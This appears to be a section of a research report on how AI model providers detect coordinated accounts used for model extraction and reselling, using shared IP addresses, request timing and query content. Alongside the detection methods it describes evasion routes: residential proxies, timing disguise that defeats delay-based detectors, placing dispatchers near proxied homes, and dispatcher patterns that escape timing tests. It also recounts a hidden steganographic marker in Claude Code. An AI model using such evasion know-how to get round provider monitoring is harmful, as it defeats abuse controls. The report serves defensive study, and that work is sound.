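A shared IP address is good evidence of a link between accounts only if few customers use it and the accounts keep appearing on it together. Mobile carriers put thousands of strangers behind one address. Someone running fake accounts can rent millions of home IP addresses so that the accounts rarely share one.

### What an address tells a provider

An operator can't invent an IP address, because the model's answers go back to the address that sent the request. Public registries list the network that owns each address, which usually shows whether the traffic comes from a home, a phone or a rented server. Commercial databases add a rough location, which is more reliable for countries than for cities. The provider can check its logs to see which accounts used the address before and whether it banned any of them.

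Customers of a model service often run their programs on rented servers, so a rented server's address is normal there. The same address would look suspicious on a social network, where people normally use phones and browsers. Cloud companies may also send many customers' traffic out through the same few addresses.

IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Internet companies that run short use carrier-grade address sharing, which puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address. The subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Internet companies also reassign addresses from one household to another, which is called "churn", so two strangers can use the same address a week apart. A machine learning provider can avoid most of these false links by counting only accounts that use an address on the same day, but it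 will then miss accounts that take turns using it.

The newer version, IPv6, has the opposite problem. A household commonly gets a range of 2⁶⁴ addresses, and its devices switch between them for privacy. If a provider compared full addresses, two accounts in the same house would seem unrelated, and an operator with one rented server could give every account its own address. Providers can instead compare just the first 64 of an address's 128 bits, which identify the range. This can still miss links between accounts, because some customers get 65,536 such ranges, and it can suggest false links, because some hosting companies put several customers in one range.

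### A mobile gateway and a home connection

Suppose 5,000 of a service's accounts connect through one mobile carrier's gateway. Linking every pair of them creates about 12.5 million links. If the accounts all belong to strangers, every link is false. If 200 belong to one campaign, 19,900 of the links, or about 1 in 630, connect two of the campaign's accounts. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because the innocent customers also return to the gateway every day.

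Suppose 40 accounts use one home broadband address at overlapping times on 20 days out of 30. They form only 780 pairs, but each link is much stronger evidence. Few households have 40 customers of the same service, and reassignment of the address would explain strangers using it one after another, but not at the same time. If the internet provider then gives the line a new address and all 40 accounts appear there the next day, they almost certainly share a connection, though they could still belong to people in a small office or a student house.

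A provider can discount mobile gateways only if it can identify their addresses, and carriers rarely publish a list. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed describe a classifier they built for this at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. They trained and tested it on over 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies (services that forward other people's traffic), and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. The most useful clue was the diversity of traffic from an address, because thousands of people use many kinds of browser and visit unrelated sites, while one automated scanner may send as many requests that all look alike.

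The classifier correctly labeled 98% of the test addresses, which came from ranges that were not in its training data. Most of its errors were labeling VPNs and proxies as carrier gateways. An operator of fake accounts would benefit from this mistake if a provider treated carrier gateways more leniently.

Giotsas and Fayed also found that websites limited the request rate of carrier-shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses, even though bots sent a smaller share of their requests (7% on average, compared with 13.1%). This burden falls mostly on poorer countries. Registries gave out the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe, so carriers in Africa and South Asia have far fewer addresses per user. An AI company that allows one free trial per address might turn away a student in Lagos because a stranger sharing the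 same address had already used the trial.

### EvilCohort: looking for several shared addresses

One common address says little, but two accounts are unlikely to share ten by chance. Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015), in *EvilCohort*, used this to find accounts run through botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one criminal's control. A botnet has a limited number of computers, and its owner often logs in to the same accounts from many of them. The researchers' detector, EvilCohort, works on one day of records at a time:

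1. It lists the addresses that each account used and drops accounts with too few.
2. It links every two remaining accounts that share an address. The weight of the link is the number of addresses they share.
3. It puts each account in a group of its own, then moves accounts between groups as long as this raises the weight of links inside groups above what random linking would produce.
4. It treats each group as a single account and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

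The first step removes most people on a mobile gateway, because an ordinary customer uses only two or three addresses a day. It also removes any colluding account that stays on one address.

The researchers tested EvilCohort on one day of email from 21.4 million accounts at a large webmail company. They already knew of 170,427 accounts that had sent mostly spam.

| Minimum addresses per account | Accounts flagged | Known spammers caught | Flagged accounts judged innocent |
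|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 56% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0.7% | 0% |

Grouping greatly improved precision. If the company had flagged every account that used at least ten addresses, 32% of those flagged would have been innocent, compared with 1.7% for EvilCohort.

EvilCohort flagged 1.2 million accounts over five months with the minimum set at ten, and the researchers judged 1.9% of them to be innocent. Their test was lenient because it accepted a whole group as malicious if at least 10% of its members were known spammers. The company's filter had caught spam that day from only 59% of the flagged accounts. Since the filter also misses spam, precision was probably between 59% and 98%.

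Most of the wrongly flagged groups were small. In the one-day test, 48 of the 116 groups were false alarms. These averaged nine accounts each, while the malicious groups averaged 370 or more. Stringhini and colleagues suspected that churn had created the small groups. A minimum group size would have removed many of them while losing few correct detections.

EvilCohort also found 83 groups, containing 111,647 accounts in total, in eight days of logins to four social networks. One group of 5,727 accounts behaved much like ordinary users, except for bursts of synchronized activity. The researchers concluded that criminals had hijacked these accounts and that the owners were still using them. A stolen API key would produce the same mixture of legitimate and criminal activity on a model service.

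An operator can evade EvilCohort by giving each account its own IP address. This was inconvenient for botnet owners, because losing an infected computer made its account useless and losing an account left its computer idle. Operators today can rent replacement addresses.

### Millions of home addresses for rent

A residential proxy service sells access to other people's home connections. A customer's request goes to the service's gateway, which passes it to a phone, television box or other device in someone's home. The device forwards the request to the website, so the website receives only the household's IP address.

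To get access to these devices, some proxy companies pay app developers to include proxy code in games or weather apps, and some pay people to share their connection. Google (2026) also found devices that came with malware already installed. Many owners don't know that strangers are using their connection.

These networks are large, though their exact size is uncertain. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) recorded 2,122,255 different addresses from 58.5 million test requests sent through two services, PacketStream and IPRoyal, to servers the researchers controlled. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bright Data, the largest provider, has over 72 million addresses in 195 countries. Such counts overstate the number of devices, because addresses change and one device can appear under several.

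A pool of this size removes most of the overlap that EvilCohort needs. Suppose a campaign has 3,500 accounts, as many as Alibaba used on its busiest day, and each account uses 50 random addresses a day. The average account would share an address with about 1,400 of the others if the addresses came from a botnet of 5,000 computers, but with only about four if they came from a pool of two million home addresses. Clustering might still connect the campaign through these few links, but it would also include unrelated customers of the same proxy service.

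Residential proxies also make address reputation less useful. A home address often has no history of abuse, and blocking it may harm the household more than the operator, who can switch to another. But some operators reuse a small set of addresses. Okta, which sells login software, counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company between June 2023 and July 2026, all from 251 addresses. That is an average of about 420 per address, so even a simple limit per address would have been enough to detect them.

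In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that Google took legal action to seize domains that controlled the hijacked devices and added protections for Android users. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reported that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use the network in one week.

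The action removed millions of devices, but Google later found that proxy companies that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. In July, Google acted against a second network, NetNut, which had at least two million devices and supplied many other proxy brands. During one week in June, 316 threat groups used addresses that probably belonged to NetNut. Such operations may raise prices or interrupt a campaign, but they are unlikely to end the supply of proxy addresses.

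### Detecting a proxy by its delays

A server can sometimes detect a proxy by comparing how long two kinds of message take to return. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer in India who connects to an American server through a proxy in Canada. A basic network test reaches only the proxy and returns in 35 milliseconds. A message that the customer's browser has to answer travels on to India and takes 250 milliseconds, and the 215-millisecond difference reveals the proxy.

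The researchers flagged connections with a difference above 50 milliseconds. In controlled tests, 89% of VPN connections exceeded this threshold, but only 64% did among volunteers from 37 countries. In most missed cases, the user was within 650 miles of the VPN server. An operator could therefore hide the detour by running its dispatcher on a rented server near the homes whose addresses it uses.

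The full system wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections. With so few tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean 30,000 customers on a service with a million. The browser test also won't work for a program that calls an API, because the program doesn't run the web page's code. A provider could instead compare the delay in setting up the basic connection with the delay in setting up encryption, since any program has to do both.

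The proxy company can also disguise the delays by changing when packets are sent. Ali and colleagues showed that this could reduce the share of a proxy's connections caught by delay-based detectors from 99% to 8%. No proxy companies had yet been seen using such advanced evasion, probably because few networks were trying to block them.

Ali and colleagues developed a method that also uses other traffic patterns. When applied to traffic as a website sees it, the method caught 98% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of direct ones. If 1% of a service's connections came through such proxies, at least 83% of the flagged connections would be proxied. But the researchers studied only one proxy company, and they used scripts browsing the web on a simulated phone to stand in for ordinary users. Programs that send prompts to a language model produce different traffic, so an AI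 company would have to test the method on its own customers' traffic.

### Fingerprints that survive a change of address

A program that opens an encrypted connection first sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. These lists differ between programs, so a provider can use them as a connection fingerprint. A residential proxy forwards encrypted traffic without changing it, so the fingerprint identifies the operator's software, not the device in the home. If 500 accounts in 500 homes have the same rare fingerprint, they probably use the same program. A common fingerprint proves little, because thousands of customers may share it by using the provider's official software.

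Contradictions within a request can be more informative, such as a Windows browser label on a request with the fingerprint of a Python script. Stringhini and colleagues compared the number of different browser labels in a group with its number of addresses. Ordinary people had roughly one label per address, because they use one browser at home and another at work. Botnets tended to have far fewer labels than addresses, because their software sent the same label from every infected computer. The results varied widely between groups, so this ratio is better as supporting evidence than as a test on its own.

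A browser also reveals the computer's time zone and preferred language. An account with a Singapore IP address and a computer set to the Shanghai time zone may be using a proxy, but its owner may also be travelling or using a company VPN. It is not well established how often such mismatches mislead a provider.

### Anthropic's use of addresses and its hidden marker

Anthropic listed "IP address correlation" first among the evidence it used to attribute the February campaigns, followed by request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not report how many accounts shared an address or how many innocent customers used the same address.

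Anthropic's September disclosures show how much the type of address matters. The company traced the dating-app studio's traffic to a single proxy server in the United States, which is much stronger evidence than a shared mobile gateway would be. In contrast, most of the 5,380 accounts that relayed traffic from Moonshot's customers appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so checking each account's country would not have linked them to a Chinese company.

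A relay hides its customers' IP addresses from the provider. Anthropic tried to get around this with a hidden check in Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on the customer's computer. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check first appeared in a version released on April 2, 2026. If the customer was using a proxy, Claude Code looked for a Chinese time zone, a Chinese web address or a connection to a Chinese AI laboratory.

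Claude Code recorded the result by making tiny changes to the prompt line that gives today's date. Because this line was part of the prompt, a relay would pass it on to Anthropic unless the relay's operator knew to remove it. A developer writing as Thereallo found the code in his own copy at the end of June and described it in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

It-daily reported that an Anthropic engineer told users the marker was an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorized resellers and distillation. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The security company Malwarebytes pointed out that developers give Claude Code access to their files and command line and don't expect it to contain a hidden channel. The software developer Schmalbach checked the code and called it "covert route fingerprinting" but not proven spyware. He noted that companies use the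 same setting to send requests through their own gateways, so an employee visiting Shanghai could resemble a relay's customer.

According to Okta, Anthropic agreed to remove the marker and said it had developed other ways to detect this abuse. The information it collected was fairly limited, and announcing the check would have helped relays defeat it. But customers could not consent to a check they didn't know about, and Anthropic published no error rate to show that the benefit justified the secrecy.

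### Privacy and people on shared networks

Address logs can reveal where customers live, work and travel, but a provider doesn't need the original addresses to find groups of accounts. A security company had disguised the account names and addresses in the social network data that Stringhini and colleagues used. EvilCohort worked just as well on this data, because it only needs to detect when two addresses are the same.

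A provider could get the same protection by hashing each address with a secret key. If the hash used no key, anyone who obtained the logs could hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look up the matches. The provider would have to record the network's owner and rough location before hashing, since it can't work them out from the hash.

People can still be falsely accused when a campaign disguises its addresses. Proxy detectors flag people who use a VPN for privacy or to avoid censorship. Households whose devices forward a campaign's traffic are at risk too. In the earlier example, 3,500 accounts using 50 addresses each would send traffic through about 168,000 homes in a day. If one home in a hundred had a customer of the same AI service, nearly 1,700 innocent households would have accounts that shared an address with the campaign. The provider could spare most of them by linking accounts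 only if they shared at least two addresses that day. But that rule would also miss almost all of the campaign, because only about five of its 6.1 million pairs of accounts would meet it.

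## What does the timing of queries reveal?

Request times can link accounts that share no payment card, device or IP address. An operator can rent millions of home IP addresses, but its own software still controls when each request is sent. Some colluding accounts act at the same moments, and Facebook has caught millions of accounts by looking for this pattern. Others take turns, because a few programs work through a long list of accounts. In tests on AI traffic, turn-taking was good evidence for finding the rest of a campaign once some of its accounts were known, but poor evidence for finding a campaign when none were.

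### Accounts that like the same pages

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a Facebook detector for fake "likes". A page with many likes seems popular and reaches more people, so spammers sell likes to page owners. An account can like a page only once, so a seller needs many accounts. Because accounts are hard to get, the seller reuses them for many customers.

CopyCatch looks for at least *n* accounts that all liked the same *m* pages at about the same times. If L(*i*, *j*) is the time at which account *i* liked page *j*, each page must have some central time t(*j*) such that

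|L(*i*, *j*) − t(*j*)| ≤ Δt

for every account in the group. Each page has its own central time, so a group that liked one page in January and another in July still counts. In practice, an account needs to match on only a set share of the pages. The search works as follows:

1. CopyCatch picks one like at random and collects the accounts that liked that page at about that time.
2. It finds the *m* pages that most of these accounts liked close together.
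3. It keeps the accounts that match on enough of those pages and moves each page's central time to the average of their likes.
4. It repeats the last two steps for a few rounds, by which time the group has usually settled.

Facebook runs this search from many random starting points at once and keeps its real limits secret. Beutel and colleagues illustrate it with limits of 20 accounts, 5 pages and one week. Without a detector, a seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages to promote could deliver 100,000 likes immediately. Under these limits, all 1,000 accounts could like the first four pages, but only 19 could like each of the other 96, for a total of 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes. This calculation assumes that the seller fills one order after another. It is not a guaranteed maximum, because the best possible strategy depends on a mathematical problem from 1951 that was still unsolved when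 the paper appeared.

Facebook's staff checked 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and found that all 22 had produced likes by deceit. With so few groups checked, the true share could be as low as about 87%. Only 5 of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13, a malicious browser extension liked pages from real people's accounts, and the other four involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Facebook removed some of the past month's likes and blocked new ones for a month, which was mild enough for real people whose accounts had been misused.

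### SynchroTrap

People log in, upload photos and send prompts repeatedly, which makes CopyCatch's calculation far too slow. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, introduced SynchroTrap for repeated actions:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the network address used or the page liked.
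2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of accounts, which is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions.
4. It links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and takes the connected components as groups.
5. It discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost every account in groups above that size turned out to be malicious.

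Suppose account A uploads 10 photos from one address in a week and account B uploads 12. If 8 uploads match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. If only 2 match, it is 2 / (10 + 12 − 2) = 0.10. SynchroTrap only has to compare accounts that share an object, which makes it practical for a network with hundreds of millions of daily users.

Facebook used SynchroTrap on five kinds of action. In August 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns:

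| Action | Object that accounts share | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Person followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading a photo | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook already had other detectors for the first three actions, but they had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts that the timing method caught. Cao and colleagues also ranked the caught accounts with SybilRank, a friendship-graph method that Cao had helped design. Many ranked near the bottom, as fake accounts should, but some ranked in the middle or even near the top because they had enough real friends to pass a test based on friendships.

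The precision figures come from manual checks of random samples, but Cao and colleagues did not publish the sample sizes. At least one sample may have been tiny. Of the malicious app-install accounts that staff classified by origin, 28.6% were fake, 42.9% were controlled by malware, 21.4% were compromised through social engineering and 7.1% were something else. These percentages match 4, 6, 3 and 1 out of 14. If staff checked only 14 accounts, finding no innocent ones would be compatible with a precision of about 81%.

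Cao and colleagues also proved that SynchroTrap limits how many colluding accounts can use one object undetected, however many accounts the attacker owns. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in a detection period. For the paper's example of a week of one-hour windows, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The proof is correct, but the limit is too high to offer practical protection. Attackers' deadlines and limited machines protect Facebook in practice, because they tend to make attackers act in bursts.

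A model service would have to decide what counts as a shared object. Network addresses work badly if the operator rents them from a large pool. In the earlier example of 3,500 accounts that each use 50 of two million home addresses a day, an average account shares an address with about four others. Only about 30% of the accounts would share one within the same hour, and a single match is far too little to give a high similarity. A prompt template would be a better object, but the method would then depend on recognising similar content. The minimum group size would also have to fall, since Zhipu's pipeline of 273 accounts would barely have met it.

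### Nights, first days and model releases

Slower patterns are visible over days. Cao and colleagues plotted a week of activity by 1,000 accounts from an Instagram campaign, and the whole group started and stopped at the same times. The same plot for 1,000 ordinary users showed almost no common pattern.

The daily rhythm of requests can distinguish people from programs. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 requests each on their busiest day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person working eight hours would have to send one every 33 seconds to match that. But many honest customers also run programs all night, so the lack of a nightly pause is weak evidence of a campaign. A rhythm that doesn't fit the accounts' locations may be stronger evidence. If accounts with addresses in ten countries all go quiet during the same hours, one group of people may be using them. A multinational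 company's automated reports could produce the same pattern, however. Anthropic mentioned coordinated timing in its February disclosure but gave no figures on how often such patterns produce false positives.

The government advisory tells providers to watch for heavy use by new accounts, a pattern that follows from how quickly providers ban accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its classifiers often ban an account within two hours of its joining a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would send only about 72 requests in two hours, so an operator who expects a ban has good reason to use each account at full speed from the start. A company that has just launched a product may also use a new account heavily, so a provider has better evidence when dozens of accounts with no known connection all begin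 heavy use in the same hour.

Coordinated accounts are harder to spot by their timing when a new model is released, because every customer has a reason to try it at once. Suppose 10% of a million customers try a new model on its first day. That averages over 4,000 new users an hour, and a campaign of 200 accounts that switched together would be hard to notice among them. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours, which was therefore more useful for understanding a campaign Anthropic had already found than it would have been for finding one.

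Changes in traffic after a ban are a cleaner signal, since innocent customers have no reason to react when a provider closes somebody else's accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. A provider could list the accounts whose traffic jumps soon after a large ban and check whether they are used for the same kind of work as the banned ones.

### Accounts that take turns

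Someone copying a model doesn't need accounts to act at the same instant. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's traffic was synchronized but also divided among accounts. Both can be true on different time scales, since accounts may start and stop on the same days but alternate from second to second.

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar studied this alternation using two timestamps for each request: when it arrived and when the answer finished. The tests don't require access to what customers write, and they treat each API key as a separate account.

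Programs called workers send a campaign's requests. A worker in a closed loop waits for the whole answer to each request before sending the next, as most scripts do. A worker in an open loop sends requests without waiting for earlier answers. A relay usually runs an open loop because its customers write whenever they like. Eight workers in a closed loop can never have more than eight requests in progress, however many accounts they use, so as one account falls idle, another becomes busy.

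Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio, R. An account's occupancy is the number of its requests in progress at a given moment, and variance measures how much a number fluctuates:

R = (variance of the group's total occupancy) / (sum of the variances of each account's occupancy)

For example, if two accounts are each busy half the time, each account's occupancy has a variance of 0.25, so the denominator is 0.5.

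| How the two accounts behave | Requests in progress | Variance of the total | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | Always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| They are busy at the same moments | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 |

For a larger example, suppose 8 workers are each busy 80% of the time and choose among 40 keys at random. The number of busy workers has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. A given worker is using a given key 0.8 / 40 = 2% of the time, so each key's occupancy has a variance of 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.157. Over 40 keys, that adds up to 6.27, and R is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2. In general, if workers are busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose among *M* keys at random,

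R = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*)

The formula doesn't contain the number of workers. R is lower because the workers are nearly always busy, which keeps the total almost constant.

Ordinary daily rhythms would raise R, because unrelated customers are all busier in the afternoon. Khilar removes such slow changes by dividing time into short blocks, such as 20 seconds, and subtracting each block's average. Comparing several block lengths also shows how long a worker stays on one key. An overloaded server can raise R too, but not lower it, because everyone's answers slow down at once. In Khilar's tests, overload never made independent users look as if they were taking turns.

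### Rings, hand-offs and the number of workers

R shows that accounts share workers. Finer patterns show how the dispatcher chooses an account for each request.

Many dispatchers use round-robin rotation, sending request 1 on key 1, request 2 on key 2, and so on to key 40, then returning to key 1. If all the workers share one counter, the busy keys at any moment are neighbours on the list. Keys 1 to 8 might be busy, then 2 to 9, then 3 to 10. When key 5 is busy, key 6 usually is too, but key 25 rarely is. The provider doesn't know the order of the operator's list, but it can calculate the correlation between each pair of keys and place each key beside those it overlaps with most, which arranges the keys in a ring.

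The number of neighbours that overlap is roughly the number of requests the dispatcher sends in the time one answer takes, or about six at two requests a second and three seconds per answer. Khilar predicted the exact shape of the overlap from measured delays and answer times, and the predictions closely matched the data. An investigator who has recovered the ring knows the order of the operator's account list and can predict which account the campaign will use next after a ban.

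If each worker instead goes through the list with its own counter, a worker that finishes on key 5 always moves to key 6. The provider sees many hand-offs, in which an answer ends on one key and a request starts on another a moment later, and the same key usually follows any given key. Refusals can also produce hand-offs. In several of Khilar's pools (groups of accounts that share a dispatcher), workers switched keys when the service refused a request for exceeding a limit. A request then started on another key in the pool within 0.3 seconds far more often than chance would explain.

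Khilar tested these signatures on a small language model that served simulated campaigns and 400 simulated users. The last two columns below are z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a pattern exceeds the level expected by chance. Khilar set the alarm threshold at 6 before the run.

| Group of accounts | R | Ring | Favourite successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, random choice of key | 0.10 | 2.8 | −13.0 |
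| Campaign, one shared counter | 0.12 | 47.9 | −5.0 |
| Campaign, one counter per worker | 0.09 | 1.2 | 79.5 |
| Relay with a shared counter | 1.17 | 50.8 | −9.2 |
| Honest company, random choice of key | 0.10 | −3.3 | −7.3 |
| One steady worker per key | 1.01 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 40 independent users | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

One statistic is not enough. The relay's customers write independently, so R gives no sign of a common operator, but the order in which the relay uses its keys does. Rules based on these numbers labeled all 12 groups as expected in this run, and 11 of 12 when Khilar repeated the run on an overloaded server.

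Timing also reveals how many workers a campaign has. By Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, the number of workers that are always busy is

K = λ × (D + G)

where λ is the number of requests per second, D the average length of an answer and G the average pause before a worker's next request. Two requests a second, with three-second answers and one-second pauses, require 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 workers. The provider can measure λ and D directly. It estimates G from the extra requests that start shortly after each answer ends. Most of Khilar's estimates were within half a worker of the truth, although adding random waits to a campaign with 8 workers raised the estimate to 9.1.

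The same formula shows when to expect accounts to take turns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 35 a second. If each request plus its pause took 10 seconds, about 350 workers could have handled this traffic, so the campaign's 3,500 accounts would have had to take turns. If each took 100 seconds, which is plausible for long programming tasks, the campaign would have needed about 3,500 workers, enough for each account to have its own.

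### From a few known accounts to the rest

A content alarm usually flags only the accounts whose prompts triggered it. Khilar's main proposal is to use these as seed accounts and rank all other accounts by how well their timing fits that of the seeds. An account scores highly if it is busy when the seeds are idle, starts requests just after the seeds' answers end, or is busy at the same time as the seeds. The method chooses among these three scores by hiding one seed at a time and checking which score is best at finding it again.

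Khilar tested the method on 742 keys, giving it 20% of each group as seeds and 20 minutes of traffic. Two copies of the model shared the work in two different ways, so some results are ranges.

| How the dispatcher chooses a key | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random, for an honest company | 1.00 |
| Sends each request on two keys and keeps the first answer | 0.98 |
| By a hash of the task's name | 0.94 |
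| At random, for a campaign | 0.92–0.95 |
| Moves to another key after a refusal | 0.79–0.81 |
| Shared counter | 0.72 |
| Keeps a key for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |

Expansion from a few seed accounts does poorly on a group run from a shared counter, because each account correlates only with its neighbours on the ring and the seeds may not be near the other accounts. The ring test found every account in the same group. In an earlier run, expansion did no better than chance (0.5) on AI agents that kept one key for a whole task.

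Even the better results leave many innocent accounts among the suspects. An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a colluding one. That is about 35 accounts out of 700, but 50,000 out of a million. In an earlier run with 703 keys, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign contained, and 72% of them were colluding for the campaign that chose keys at random. On a large service, a provider would first need to limit the search, for example to accounts that use the same model or opened in the same month. It would also need trustworthy seeds, because the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of them were unrelated to the campaign.

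The method's main advantage is speed. In that earlier run, ten minutes of traffic gave an AUC of 0.86 or more for the two groups that chose keys at random. If Anthropic's classifiers take up to two hours to ban an account, a provider has time to look for the group's other accounts before the ban. Timing can also find accounts that an operator bought or stole separately, which may share nothing with the seeds except the software that controls them.

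### Two relays in real traffic

Khilar then tested the detectors on a public record of requests to Chutes, a service that runs AI models for outside customers. The record includes when each request started and finished, but not its content. Khilar used three separate hours of the record, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Khilar developed the final settings on one hour and kept the other two for testing. Nobody knows which real accounts belonged to campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour.

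Expansion worked as well as before. The four dispatchers with the best results in the table had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 in every hour. The rules also gave 10 of the 11 simulated groups the expected label. When Khilar drew random groups of 40 real accounts, the rules left at least 96% of them unflagged.

The search also found real accounts that shared a dispatcher. In the first hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to one model. Random assignment would have given the counts a standard deviation of about 14, with most falling between about 160 and 215. A round-robin counter produces counts this even, and the timing independently showed a ring with a z-score of 53.5. The planned search missed a similar relay of 56 accounts in another hour, which Khilar found only after noticing the miss and repeating the search on the busiest accounts.

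Neither relay was necessarily abusive. Khilar did not try to identify the owners, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on an open platform. The coordination in another group was probably innocent. Its 16 accounts each queried a different model, and each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments as the others. Somebody was probably comparing 16 models on the same questions.

Blind search, which looks for rings among all accounts without any seeds, failed to find the simulated rings in all three hours. The reason is that unrelated accounts also overlap by chance, and these coincidences add up as the number of accounts grows. The strength of a ring is

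θ = sum of c(*d*) × cos(2π*d*/*M*), for *d* from 1 to *M* − 1

where c(*d*) is the correlation between keys *d* places apart on a ring of *M* keys. It is large when neighbours overlap and keys on opposite sides do not. The time needed to find a ring among *N* accounts is then about

T = κ² × *N* × τ / θ²

Here τ is roughly how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, about 5.3 seconds in this traffic, and κ is a correction that Khilar measured as 3.2. For the relay of 46 accounts, θ was 6.8 and *N* was 3,014, which gives 59 minutes, and the search found the whole relay when it had 60 minutes of data. The relay of 56 accounts had a weaker ring (θ was 5.2) and needed 102 minutes, which explains why the planned search missed it in a one-hour record. Khilar made these comparisons after seeing the results, but had measured κ on a different, simulated ring.

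The simulated rings had a strength of only about 2.7. By the same formula, finding one among 3,000 accounts would take more than six hours. On a service with a million active accounts, even the relay of 46 would take about two weeks to find, and the operator might have replaced every account by then. Searching a smaller set of accounts shortens the time in proportion.

False alarms were also harder to control than in the simulations. Among groups of heavy users in one test hour, 4% had a ring or successor score above 6, although Khilar had predicted at most 1%. All of these groups contained at least one member of the real relay, but some contained only one or two. A provider would have to set the threshold from its own past traffic and recheck it when usage changes.

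### What timing cannot separate

A company that spreads its work over several of its own keys is indistinguishable from a campaign that does the same. In the tests, the honest company had the same R as the campaign that chose keys at random, and expansion from a few keys found the rest more reliably for the company than for any campaign. If the keys all belong to one billing account, the provider already knows they are connected. Resellers and teams that share credentials are harder to recognise.

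The precision of a blind search therefore depends on how common honest sharing is. If there are ten honest groups for every campaign, 1 alarm in 11, or 9%, is correct. Each hour of the Chutes record contained one rotating group of real accounts. At that rate, a service with a million active accounts would have to investigate roughly 300 to 600 groups, though Khilar expects fewer on services that verify their customers. Starting from an alarm about extraction avoids most of this work, but if that alarm is wrong, the service will accuse the rest of an innocent company when it expands the search.

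At the other extreme, a campaign that runs one steady worker per key looks exactly like honest batch jobs, such as programs that summarise documents overnight. Khilar proved that no timing test can catch a larger share of these campaigns than the share of such honest customers it wrongly flags, even if the provider deliberately delays answers. The same holds for an open loop that sends requests at random times on random keys. The natural behaviour of a relay's customers can produce this pattern and hide the relay, even if its operator makes no effort to disguise it.

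How much evasion slows an attacker depends on the provider's limits. Khilar simulated an attacker who knew every detector, with real Chutes traffic as the background. Campaigns that rotated through a shared counter never escaped detection, even with random waits of up to 30 seconds, but some other arrangements did. When limits on requests per account were loose, the best of these lost almost no speed. Under tight limits, it kept 55% to 61% of the speed of ordinary rotation with 8 workers, and 83% to 87% with 40. Expansion from seeds was the easiest method to defeat, since a small change in the software's timing reduced the method's AUC from above 0.9 to 0.69. Khilar recommends it against operators who use standard tools unmodified.

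Timing tests also need enough requests from each account. Khilar's tests on Chutes included only accounts with at least 10 requests in the hour. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 36 an hour at their peak and Zhipu's about 12. But Xiaomi's averaged about 13 a day, the accounts in Moonshot's relay about 6, and those in OpenAI's case 2. Unless the accounts in these last three groups sent their requests in short bursts, they would have made too few per hour for these tests.

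## Can the content of queries link accounts when nothing else does?

When timing reveals nothing and the accounts share no card, device or address, a provider can still compare their queries. Khilar studied how well this works by hiding simulated campaigns in real chat traffic. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with related questions caught simple campaigns in most weeks and many campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions as a disguise. But colluding accounts made up a large share of the traffic in these tests, and the monitor also reacted to innocent groups that shared an unusual subject.

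### Real conversations with campaigns added

The traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymized IP address as one account, so people who shared an address were counted together, and anyone who used several addresses was counted more than once. The first part of the study used about a million messages from 56 weeks between April 2023 and April 2024, and kept the last 24 weeks for testing.

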